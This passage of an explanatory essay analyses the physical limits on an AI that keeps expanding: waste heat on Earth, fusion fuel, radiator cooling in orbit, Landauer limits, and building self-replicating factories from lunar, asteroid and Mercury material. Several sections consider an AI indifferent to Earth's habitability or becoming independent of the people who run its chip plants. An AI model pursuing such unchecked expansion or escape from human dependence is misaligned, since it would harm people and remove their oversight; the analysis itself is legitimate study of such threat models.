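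A solar panel mostly uses light that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on a patch of bright desert that reflects 30 watts. A panel that reflects 10 watts absorbs 20 more than the desert would. If it turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, it supplies 20 watts, so it adds one watt of heat per watt of electricity, a third of what the fission plant adds. On grassland that reflects 20 watts, it adds half a watt of heat per watt of electricity. Balbi and Lingam calculate that figure to be about 0.3 watts for a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel over ground with Earth's average reflectivity.

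So the heat limit is three to six times stricter for fission than for ordinary solar panels. This matters for the fast-growth forecasts because the equipment that Binder thinks could double within weeks is solar, and it might run short of land or metal before it overheated the planet. But solar power also has a heat limit. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, Earth would absorb all the sunlight it now reflects and, by the simple formula, warm by about 27 K.

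Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming it down wouldn't help either, because the energy would still end up as heat on Earth. To avoid the limit, the computers' owner would have to use the power off Earth as well as produce it there. Abbot and Malani point out that using power in space would make the limit irrelevant, even if people stayed on Earth. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* also finds, using an economic model, that growth can continue indefinitely only if people do something about waste heat.

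*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) offers the heat limit as a reason to put AI data centres in space. It quotes Musk, who calls this "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the whole output of its star. The physics is right, but the heat limit is a weak reason to build anything in orbit at today's scale, because data centres produce so little of the planet's heat. Computers in space also need radiators to get rid of the heat they produce.

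### How long Earth's fuels would last

An AI could also ignore sunlight and use the fuel on Earth. By far the largest store is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. Each cubic metre of seawater holds 33 grams of it, and the oceans hold about 1.39 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water, so there are some 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kg in all. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that complete fusion would release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. Dividing by the Sun's output gives

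1.58 × 10³¹ J / 3.86 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 41,000 seconds

or about 11 and a half hours. All the fusion fuel in the oceans is therefore worth about half a day of sunshine, if someone could catch all of it.

Nachtrieb and Smith's totals for coal, oil, gas and uranium, including deposits that nobody can yet extract profitably, come to about 6.4 × 10²³ joules. The Sun gives off that much in less than two thousandths of a second. Reactors that used the uranium more fully would raise the total, but it would still be negligible compared with the Sun's output.

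Earth's fuel is less scarce than this suggests. At today's rate of energy use, the deuterium would last about 26 billion years, several times longer than the Sun will. Even at the 1% level, where waste heat warms the planet by a degree, it would last some 290 million years. Heat would stop growth on Earth long before fuel did. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, fusion uses up the deuterium by 2200, but by their figures for 15% growth, Earth's surface would reach boiling point about 80 years before the fuel ran out. An AI on Earth with working fusion reactors would have a reason to go to space to get rid of heat, but not to get fuel.

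### How large an AI would have to grow

At today's scale, the energy argument for leaving Earth is weak. If data centres grew a thousandfold, they would use about 2.5 times as much energy as people now use for everything, and their waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.03 K. Solar panels covering an area about the size of Libya could supply the power. That would be an enormous project, and many people might object to it, but neither sunlight nor heat would prevent it. When companies say they are short of energy on the ground, they mean they are short of grid connections, permits and sites they can use soon.

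Data centres would have to produce about 37,000 times as much heat as in 2024 to reach the 1% level by themselves. If chips also became a million times more efficient, data centres at that level would do tens of billions of times as much computing as now. An AI with a task it can finish is unlikely to need that much, but one that keeps seeking more would eventually get there. A few decades of annual doubling would take it far past that point.

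The 1% level is a limit only for an AI that cares about keeping Earth habitable, or that has to answer to people who do. An AI indifferent to living things could double its power use only three or four more times before reaching the runaway greenhouse, which would eventually make the surface too hot for its computers as well. From the same starting point, the Sun's whole output allows nearly 38 doublings, though collecting it all would take a Dyson swarm.

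If an AI held its energy use on Earth at the 1% level and kept growing in space, most of its energy use would be in space once the total passed twice that level. The heat limit would be a reason to stop adding computers on Earth, but the AI could keep running the existing ones.

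## Cooling computers in a vacuum

Computers in space would no longer warm the Earth, but they would still have to get rid of their own heat. People often assume this is easy because space is cold. Far from any star, an object would eventually cool to about 2.7 K (−270 °C), warmed almost entirely by the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that Starcloud, a startup that wants to build orbital data centres, claims lower cooling costs as one of their benefits.

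Space is cold, but a hot machine there may take a very long time to cool to the temperature of its surroundings. The vacuum around a satellite slows heat loss, just as the vacuum between the walls of a thermos flask keeps coffee hot.

### Air, water and infrared light

On the ground, a data centre passes its heat to air or water, which its surroundings continually replace. A modern rack of AI chips uses roughly 100 kilowatts. Removing that much heat takes about 5.5 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 15 °C, or about 3.6 tonnes of water per day if the water evaporates.

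A satellite has no such surroundings. It could boil off water that it had brought along, but it would need another 3.6 tonnes every day. A liquid can still carry heat from the chips to the outside of the satellite in a closed loop, but from there the heat can leave only as infrared light. That is the job of a radiator, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power it emits:

P = σAT⁴

Here A is the emitting area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvins, and σ is the constant from the formula for Earth's temperature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 K (97 °C), each square metre emits 1,063 watts, so emitting 100 kilowatts takes 94 square metres. At 300 K (27 °C), each emits 459 watts, so the same heat takes 218 square metres. Because emission is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, lowering the temperature by 19% more than doubles the area needed.

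These areas are manageable. A flat panel emits from both sides, so a panel of only 47 square metres provides 94 square metres of radiating surface. By van Berkel's figures, the solar panels that supply 100 kilowatts cover about 250 square metres. The arithmetic also doesn't support critics of orbital computing who treat cooling as an unsolvable problem.

Van Berkel also applies the law to SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini, a satellite already in orbit. He estimates that its solar panels produce 40 kilowatts, which would take 38 square metres of surface to radiate at 370 K. Pictures suggest that the satellite has a third to a half of that area. He thinks the panels may be less efficient than he assumed, or some of the power may go into batteries during the day.

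### Heat from outside, and the temperature of the chips

A real radiator typically emits about 90% as much heat as an ideal one, which is an emissivity of 0.9. Other parts of the spacecraft also block some of its view of space, and Turyshev applies a further factor of 0.85 to account for this. Together, the two corrections raise the required radiator area from 94 square metres to 123.

A radiator also absorbs heat. Sunlight near Earth delivers more power per square metre than an ideal surface emits at 370 K, so a black radiator at that temperature would gain heat on its sunlit side. The satellite therefore has to keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun. Even then, they absorb sunlight reflected from Earth, infrared radiation from Earth, and heat from the satellite's other parts. If a radiator absorbs a fraction ξ of what it emits, its area has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ξ). Absorbing 20%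 adds 25% to the area, and absorbing 40% adds 67%.

In the example, a radiator at 370 K that absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits needs an area of 154 square metres. A radiator at 300 K in the same place absorbs just as much heat per square metre but emits far less, so it needs about 530 square metres. With the corrections, the cooler radiator has to be 3.4 times as large as the hotter one, up from 2.3 times without them.

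Designers would like hot radiators, but heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. Musk has said that makers design GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to run at 370 K (97 °C). If that is the chip's temperature, the radiator has to be cooler. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chips reach 85 to 90 °C when their liquid coolant is at 45 °C, and that the chips would have to slow down if the coolant were hotter than 60 °C. A radiator at 60 °C needs 143 square metres to radiate 100 kilowatts, before any corrections.

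Gaalema and colleagues propose a cool radiator. They would mount the chips behind the solar panels and let the whole back of each panel radiate heat. Because the back is as large as the front, it would settle at 17 to 24 °C under nearly ideal assumptions, depending on the orbit. Their practical design allows for 35 °C.

Running the chips cooler would also save electricity, because cool transistors leak less current, which lets designers lower the voltage. One estimate, extrapolated from Nvidia's published figures, is that a chip would use 0.204 joules per token (a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes) with coolant at 35 °C, 26% less than the 0.274 joules it would use at 60 °C. A surface at 35 °C also emits 27% less heat than one at 60 °C, so each token would need about the same radiator area at both temperatures. The satellite would, however, need about a quarter less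 solar panel area at 35 °C. Nobody has yet checked these estimates on real chips.

### The Landauer limit and the appeal of cold places

Writers who expect machine minds to prefer the cold have a more basic saving in mind. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. To erase a bit is to set it to 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to push at least that much out, and heat Q leaving at temperature T carries away entropy of Q/T. The heat must therefore be at least

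E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 K it is about 110 times lower.

In *SETI*, Rees suggests that advanced aliens might realise "it's easier to think at low temperatures" and move far from any star, or hibernate until the universe is cooler. The physicist Paul Davies has speculated about minds in interstellar space that exploit the extreme cold, according to Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018).

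Ćirković and Bradbury quantified the argument in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. Beyond the bright part of the galaxy, starlight weakens with the square of the distance from the centre, so the temperature of a solid object falls with the square root of the distance. By Landauer's formula, the computing done per joule rises with the square root of the distance, so a civilisation that moved twice as far out would get 41% more. The gain stops at the temperature of the cosmic background. Some gas clouds closer in are also very cold, at about 10 K, but stars form in them and they last only around a million years. Ćirković and Bradbury expect the migration to stop at some point because matter gets scarcer further out.

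### Why cold computers need enormous radiators

Scarce matter is a bigger problem than it may seem, because a cold computer needs much more radiator. Suppose a computer works exactly at the Landauer limit and erases N bits per second. It produces NkT ln 2 watts of heat, and its radiator emits σAT⁴ watts. Setting these equal gives the radiator area for each bit erased per second:

A / N = k ln 2 / σT³

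The energy per bit falls in proportion to the temperature, but the radiator area grows as the inverse cube of the temperature. Compared with a computer at 300 K, one at 30 K uses a tenth of the energy and needs a thousand times the area, and one at 3 K uses a hundredth of the energy and needs a million times the area. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out that infrared light carries a third more entropy than this reasoning assumes. This reduces the area by a quarter at every temperature, so the area still grows as the inverse cube.

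Refrigerating the chips doesn't get around this. An ideal refrigerator that moves heat from chips at 30 K to a radiator at 300 K uses nine joules of work for every joule it removes, so ten joules reach the radiator. Running the refrigerator takes the energy saved on the chips, and the total energy needed still depends on the radiator's temperature.

Wright works out what this means for a Dyson swarm, which he treats as a thin shell around the star. The shell has to radiate everything it collects, so its distance from the star sets its temperature. The most computing it can do is proportional to

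√(R/R*) − 1

where R is the radius of the shell and R* is the radius of the star. By this formula, a swarm at Neptune's distance from the Sun could do about six times as much computing as one at Earth's distance, but it would need 900 times the area. A swarm at Mercury's distance could do 59% as much with only 15% of the area. Wright concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot swarm. He considers only the limits set by physics, and his swarm at Mercury's distance would run at about 360 °C, which would destroy today's chips.

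*Dyson Spheres* (2020) also finds strongly diminishing returns from size, although it notes that the best swarms for computing are larger and colder than those for other kinds of work. Bradbury had proposed a "Matrioshka brain", a set of swarms nested like Russian dolls, each running on the heat of the one inside it. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes a version in which the first swarm releases heat at about 300 K, the second at perhaps 100 K, and the outermost near the temperature of the cosmic background. Wright finds little or no advantage in the extra layers.

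Whether a computer should run cold depends on which resource is scarce. A machine with a fixed store of fuel, plenty of material and no deadline should run cold, because it gets more computing out of each joule. A machine near the Sun has more light than it can collect but is short of equipment, so it should run its radiators as hot as its chips can tolerate.

### How far today's chips are from the limit

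None of this affects today's computers, because they use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Van Berkel describes a rack that performs about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 120 kilowatts, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 84 million times the limit for erasing one bit at 300 K. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller. If each erased about 80 bits, the gap would be roughly a factor of a million, which matches Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the improvement still possible.

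The unavoidable part of the power bill is then about a millionth of the whole, so moving the computers somewhere a hundred times colder would save less than a millionth of the bill by this route. The argument would start to matter if the unavoidable part made up perhaps a tenth of the bill, which would require chips 100,000 times more efficient. That would take 33 years if their energy use per operation halved every two years. But Davidson and colleagues expect current kinds of chip to improve only about 200-fold, so the rest would have to come from technology that nobody has built yet.

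Such technology might also get around the limit. A reversible computer would keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run its steps backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. It would still have to erase some bits to correct occasional errors, but far fewer than a conventional computer erases, so the cold would save it correspondingly less energy.

### Waiting for a colder universe

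Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, considered whether a civilisation might wait for the universe to cool instead of travelling somewhere colder. As the universe expands, the cosmic background cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years it should reach a floor near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. By Landauer's formula, a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible would gather its resources and go dormant until then, which could explain why we see no aliens. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. At that temperature, they calculate, the energy in the Earth's mass would power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would today.

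The factor of 10³⁰ is unattainable in practice, partly because the time needed to radiate entropy grows with the inverse cube of temperature. Near the minimum temperature, even a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate the entropy of a single erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic for the civilisation to wake at 10⁻⁸ K, in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, most memory errors come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't prevent. The gain would still be a factor of about 270 million.

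An AI that discounted future output even very slightly each year would not wait that long. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a dormant civilisation would experience no delay and so might not discount the wait at all, but this applies only if it discounts by experienced time rather than calendar time. They also think waiting wastes little, because a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, and a civilisation might later convert the rest into energy. An AI that could use only sunlight would lose any light it did not collect while it waited.

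Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a computer can get this gain without waiting. It can transfer entropy to anything that has not yet reached equilibrium, and today's universe is full of such things. In their view, the hypothesis overlooks this by assuming that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the cosmic background. The transfer uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, at any time and at any background temperature.

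An example shows how this works. Take two blocks of rock, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each of which needs 800 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine runs on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one, and its work goes into erasing bits. All the energy ends up in the blocks, which settle at 250 K. Their entropy has risen by

800 × [ln(250/400) + ln(250/100)] ≈ 357 joules per kelvin

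which is enough to erase 3.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the universe appears nowhere in the calculation, so the computer would gain nothing by putting it off.

Waiting for the universe to cool makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Bennett and colleagues show that once all this matter is at a single temperature, the only remaining source of work is the temperature difference between it and the colder background. A civilisation that uses this difference as soon as it appears gets very little from further cooling, while one that waits gets more work the colder the background becomes. Even at that stage, a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new reservoir. Until then, the cooling of the universe is one more reason to acquire matter, including matter that is otherwise useless.

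Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised his argument fairly, although they had to build their own model because the original paper had none. They warn that their model leaves out some features of an expanding universe. Those features might change what happens in the distant future, but they don't strengthen the case for waiting now, because an AI that stayed dormant could not later recover the lost temperature difference between the Sun and the cold sky around it.

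### Cooling at small and large scale

Cooling is no reason to put a data centre of ordinary size in space. In Turyshev's main example, one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiator. At his range of 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including structure and puncture protection, a rocket would have to lift 5 to 25 tonnes of radiator. In return, the owner avoids buying chillers and water. Van Berkel puts cooling systems at 15 to 20% of the cost of building a large data centre on the ground. Whether radiators are cheaper depends mostly on launch prices.

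Space has a cooling advantage only when machines produce enough heat to warm the Earth. In orbit around the Sun, each new machine can have its own radiator and release its heat without warming the Earth appreciably.

Radiators would still affect the size of anything built to catch all the Sun's light. At Earth's distance, a complete swarm that radiated only outwards would settle at about 120 °C. To keep its radiators at 60 °C, about the hottest coolant that today's chips tolerate at full speed, it would have to be 1.4 times as far from the Sun, which would double its area. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance would take roughly as much material as the Earth contains.

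## Raw materials and factories beyond Earth

An AI that wanted most of its infrastructure off Earth without relying on rockets from the ground would need material that is already in space, as would the builders of a Dyson swarm. Space has plenty of material but lacks the industry to turn it into computers. On Earth, that industry consists of many thousands of mines, refineries and factories that supply one another.

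### What the Moon, asteroids and Mercury contain

The Moon is the nearest large source of raw materials beyond Earth. *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014) divides its surface mainly into bright highlands, which are rich in aluminium, calcium, silicon and oxygen, and dark plains of old lava, which have more iron, magnesium and titanium. Together they contain silicon for solar cells and metal for wiring, frames and radiators, but breaking the minerals down takes a lot of energy. Producing 1,000 tonnes of oxygen from lunar rock would take two to four megawatts of power for a year.

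Carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, which a factory needs for plastics and many chemicals, are scarce on the Moon. A cubic metre of typical lunar soil contains about 206 grams of carbon, 135 of nitrogen and 76 of hydrogen. To extract them, a factory would have to heat the soil to around 700 °C. Heating a cubic metre that much takes as much energy as a square metre of ground near the lunar equator gets from the Sun in nine days.

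Craters near the Moon's poles may be a better source of water. In 2009 NASA crashed a probe into a permanently shadowed crater and measured about 5.6% water ice by mass, give or take 2.9 percentage points. If all the permanently shadowed ground held as much, its top metre would contain 2.9 billion tonnes of water. Nobody knows whether it does, and miners would have to work in the dark at temperatures that can fall below 40 K.

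Asteroids have some of what the Moon lacks. Many contain metallic iron that needs no smelting, and some are rich in carbon. *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* (Trigo-Rodríguez, Grèbol-Tomàs and colleagues, 2025) analyses 28 meteorites, nearly all from carbon-rich asteroids, and describes such asteroids as a viable source of critical materials. It also notes that water has turned the metal in some of these asteroids into less useful oxides, and that impacts have welded loose surface grains into solid rock, which makes the metal harder to separate.

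Astronomers know much less about particular asteroids than about meteorites. The University of Arizona's *Asteroid 16 Psyche Might Not Be What Scientists Expected* gives one estimate that Psyche, a large asteroid that may be the exposed core of a broken-up planetary body, is 82.5% metal. That differs from earlier estimates, and NASA won't be able to check until its probe arrives in mid-2029, according to Sarfo (2023) in *Metals from asteroids*.

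Mercury has far more metal than any asteroid. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts its mass at 3.3 × 10²³ kg, about 70% of it metal, mainly iron. Sunlight there is also more than six times as strong as at Earth's distance.

### Why abundant metals can be hard to get

These totals are a poor guide to how easy the materials are to extract. *The Mineralogical Barrier in Space*, an essay, explains why using an idea from the geologist Brian Skinner. A common element such as iron forms its own minerals, which a mine can separate from the rest of the rock before doing any chemistry. In ordinary rock, the atoms of a scarce element such as copper are scattered inside other minerals, so a refinery has to process all the rock to get them out. The essay cites estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

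Earth has copper ores because hot water moved through cracks in the crust for millions of years, dissolving the metal from large volumes of rock and depositing it in small ones. The Moon has never had flowing water or moving crustal plates. *The Mineralogical Barrier in Space* argues that, for most elements, space therefore starts in the condition Skinner feared Earth would reach after its good ores ran out.

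*Feasibility*, the engineering part of a 1980 NASA study, lists the average composition of soil from the lunar plains. At the study's assumed recovery rate of 93%, producing a tonne of each metal would take the following amounts of soil.

| Metal | Share of the soil | Tonnes of soil per tonne of metal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 13.2% | 8 |
| Aluminium | 6.8% | 16 |
| Titanium | 3.1% | 35 |
| Copper | 14.4 parts per million | 75,000 |
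| Tungsten | 0.36 parts per million | 3 million |
| Gold | 2.7 parts per billion | 400 million |

A copper mine on Earth gets a tonne of copper from a few hundred tonnes of ore.

The Moon may have some ores. Crawford rules out ores formed by hot water or living things, but thinks heavy minerals may have sunk and collected in layers as molten rock cooled. *Lunar ore geology and feasibility of ore mineral detection* (2024) supports this with a comparison of how fast crystals sink. The Moon's gravity is a sixth of Earth's, but molten lunar basalt is 10 to 100 times less viscous than the terrestrial kind. Because sinking speed is proportional to gravity divided by viscosity, crystals would sink about 1.7 to 17 times as fast as on Earth. The paper also allows for some hot-water deposits near old volcanic vents, which Crawford does not, and only prospecting can settle the disagreement.

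Asteroids also have at least one good natural ore, iron rich in platinum-group metals. These metals dissolve readily in molten iron, so when large asteroids melted, the metals sank with the iron into the core. *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013) reports that half the iron meteorites of one common type contain more than 7 parts per million of platinum-group metals, as much as the ore in the best platinum mines on Earth.

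Without ores, an AI could use the extra energy needed to extract scarce metals from other material, or design its machines to do without them. Plentiful sunlight makes the first option easier in space than on Earth, although the AI would also need equipment to collect it. As an example of the second, aluminium carries about twice as much current as the same mass of copper. The lack of ores is therefore a good reason to expect machines in space to differ from those on Earth, but only a weak reason to think they wouldn't be built.

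### A factory that builds copies of itself

An AI that had to ship every excavator and furnace from Earth could expand only as fast as rockets delivered them. A self-replicating factory would remove that limit. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic logic in the 1940s and 1950s. He imagined a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape to pick out parts and assemble a second machine, then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. Copying the tape separately solves an old puzzle about self-replication, because the instructions don't have to describe themselves.

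Von Neumann's machine was supplied with ready-made parts. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied whether a factory on the Moon could make them from soil. One of the designs in the team's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), starts with a 100-tonne "seed", which robots unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots bring in soil, a chemical plant separates it into elements, a workshop turns these into parts, and other robots assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed makes 100 tonnes of its own machinery per year.

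If each factory then builds one copy of itself per year, there are 512 factories after ten working years, and together they produce 51,200 tonnes a year. The study's more famous forecast, about a million tonnes a year after ten years, assumes that all existing factories cooperate on each new one and that doubling the number of factories always halves the construction time. The number of factories then grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. This small difference in growth rate makes the forecast 24 times larger after ten years, so none of these totals is a reliable prediction.

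### Closure, and what still has to come from Earth

The forecast also assumes that the factories need nothing from Earth. A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by kind, that it can make without outside supply. Earlier work cited in *Feasibility* found that space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure. *Feasibility* calls the remaining parts "vitamin parts" because, like a body with vitamins, a factory needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them.

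At 95% closure by mass, 1,000 tonnes of new factory needs 50 tonnes of parts from Earth, known as vitamin parts. This makes a first lunar factory much more practical. But if the factory doubles in size every year, so does the mass of vitamin parts it needs each year. A 100-tonne factory would need 5 tonnes in its first year and 2,560 tonnes in its tenth.

Sooner or later, the rockets would fall behind. If they can land S tonnes of parts per year and closure is c, the most new factory that anyone can build in a year is

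S / (1 − c)

If 1,000 tonnes of imports land each year, a factory with 95% closure, meaning it makes 95% of its new mass locally, can add at most 20,000 tonnes a year. At 99.9% closure, the limit is a million tonnes. The factory can grow exponentially until it reaches that limit, but afterwards it can add only the same amount each year, however many robots it has.

Closure by kind can matter more than closure by mass. A factory that makes 99.9% of its own mass but no ball bearings will stop when its bearings wear out. Adding a machine to make bearings may not be enough, because that machine has parts of its own. According to the study, the list of parts is finite if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part to make it. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of parts ends up with 2,000 if the average is 0.5, and with 10,000 if it is 0.9. If the average is one or more,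 the list never ends. Earth's economy makes all its own machines, so full closure is possible at that size, but nobody knows how small a closed factory can be.

Materials set a similar problem, which the study measured with an extraction ratio, R. This is the mass of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is a given element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the plant recovers. Suppose half of a machine's mass is iron and 1% is copper. The iron requires about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine, but the copper requires about 750 kg. Replacing the copper with aluminium would require no extra soil, because the 4 kg already dug for iron contain plenty of aluminium.

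The team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process per kilogram of machinery, using three lists of materials. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg, while one designed around 18 elements would need 45 kg. In every case, 2 to 14 kg was enough to supply 90% of the materials, so most of the soil would be processed to obtain the last 10%. The study concluded that importing that 10% from Earth might be more economical.

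### A smaller start on the Moon

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a plan, first published in 2013, for landing much less than 100 tonnes. It starts with 7.7 tonnes of machines rather than a factory that can copy itself. They include excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people operate from Earth. These machines make a second generation that is worse than the first, because its "mongrel alloys" are so weak that the parts have to be 2.5 times as heavy. Each later generation makes better materials and more complicated parts, and the sixth makes everything.

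If each generation takes two years, the plan requires 12 to 41 tonnes from Earth in total. Sending 12 tonnes would leave 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots on the Moon by the end. Sending 41 tonnes would allow faster manufacturing and leave up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots. If the industry then tripled every year, its energy use would pass that of the United States in another 11 years.

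A lot depends on how fast the printers work. The first set of machines includes eight printers, each assumed to print 0.5 kg per hour and run 70% of the time. Together they would produce about 25 tonnes of parts per year, enough to print a second-generation set in nine months. But commercial printers of the time managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg per hour. At 0.1 kg per hour, the same set would take 3.7 years, long enough for many of the original machines to break down. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in them, which is much quicker.

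The 12-tonne launch figure comes from a model that its developers describe as very rough, and which leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying their operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the hardware and running a lunar outpost alongside it would take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. That is affordable, but a far larger commitment than launching 12 tonnes.

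The plan also relies on Moravec's timetable for robots, in which they match lizards by 2020, mice by 2030, monkeys by 2040 and people by 2050. Abstract reasoning comes last in his scheme, but software has reached that stage decades early, so the open question is now whether robots can do the physical work. Metzger and colleagues expected that within a couple of decades robots would build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, but nobody has yet shown robots doing that anywhere.

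### Why chips are the hardest part

Electronics make up about 390 kg, or 5%, of the 7.7 tonnes in the first set of machines. A lunar industry that made everything except electronics would therefore have about 95% closure, and 1,000 tonnes of similar machinery would need 50 tonnes of electronics from Earth. Metzger and colleagues want the third generation to make 90% of its electronics, which would reduce these imports to 5 tonnes. The fifth would make 99%, reducing them to half a tonne.

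The remaining half tonne is mostly chips, which are difficult to make even where the raw material is plentiful. A chip is silicon with tiny amounts of other elements, and silicon makes up a fifth of lunar soil. But the silicon has to be extremely pure, which Crawford thinks may be hard to achieve on the Moon. To make a chip weighing a few grams, a plant prints circuits onto the silicon, layer by layer, using lithography machines, which project patterns of light very precisely. The most advanced of these machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed factory, and a plant needs many other kinds of equipment as well.

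It makes sense to ship chips from Earth for as long as possible. Smithsonian Magazine's *Moon First—Mine Asteroids Later* gives the general rule of launching only complex things that are hard to make in space and getting the "dumb mass" there. But Metzger and colleagues find that with exponential growth, even chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

An AI would reach that point sooner than a mining company, because it would be expanding to get more computers, so chips would be a larger share of what it built. Even so, a lunar industry could make solar panels and radiators, which are fairly simple and account for much of the mass of an orbital data centre, and combine them with chips from Earth. The AI could then move most of its infrastructure, by mass, off Earth, but it would still need the chip plants on the ground, and the people who run them unless it had robots that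 could.

The AI might also settle for worse chips. The first chips made on the Moon would have fewer transistors than chips from Earth, but they would be good enough to run an excavator. If they used a hundred times as much energy per calculation, a data centre would need a hundred times the area of solar panels and radiators to do the same work. That would be ruinously expensive on Earth, but if the AI's factories made panels at almost no cost, it could be cheaper than building a modern chip plant.

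### A study that asked chatbots

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), a preprint from the University of Tokyo, tries to estimate how long it would take before AI systems could keep themselves running without people. It lists 21 technologies they would need, including self-repair, spare parts, mining and self-replication, and rates the difficulty of each in four situations: with people on hand to help, with people helping remotely, without people on Earth, and without people in space. The scale runs from 1, for problems that people could solve within a few years, to 5, for those that might take more than a century.

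Yamakawa got the ratings from language models, asking versions of ChatGPT three times and Google's Gemini twice. In four of the five runs, the technologies were rated harder as human help decreased, and hardest in space, where most would take over a century. The second Gemini run reversed the order. It rated most of the technologies at 2.5 for an AI alone in space, which would mean a few decades, and harder with human help.

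Yamakawa offers reasons why the reversed run might be right, such as abundant solar energy, a stable environment and freedom from regulation. Some are reasonable points about space, but they don't explain why human help would make self-repair harder to develop. When the same model gives opposite answers to the same question, the more likely explanation is that its ratings are unreliable. The space ratings also rest on the assumption that someone has already solved the basic problem of building facilities there, which is much of what makes space difficult.

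Yamakawa warns readers not to trust the predictions too much. The list of technologies is more useful than the ratings because it shows how much an AI would need besides intelligence. He also notes that people have something to bargain with until AI systems can maintain their own hardware.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe the largest project of this kind. Their paper is mainly about how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and it needs a Dyson swarm to power the launches. They propose to build the swarm from Mercury, using the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. They make five assumptions:

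1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power.
2. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet, and the rest into processing or losses.
4. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

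On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years.

The swarm grows this fast because its collectors power the lifting of material for more collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. A third of that becomes useful power, and a tenth of the useful power, 300 million watts, goes into lifting material off the planet. Each kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape, so a square kilometre of collectors can lift 33 kg per second, half of it suitable for making collectors. Collectors weigh 3.92 kg per square metre, so in five years one square kilometre provides the material for about 670 more. At that rate, growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm's 4.2 × 10¹⁶ takes just under six five-year cycles, or about 30 years.

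The same method shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Growth | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 670-fold in 5 years | 29 years |
| The cycle takes 10 years | 1,340-fold in 10 years | 53 years |
| Only 1% of the power goes into lifting | 67-fold in 5 years | 46 years |
| The factories can only double each year | 32-fold in 5 years | 55 years |

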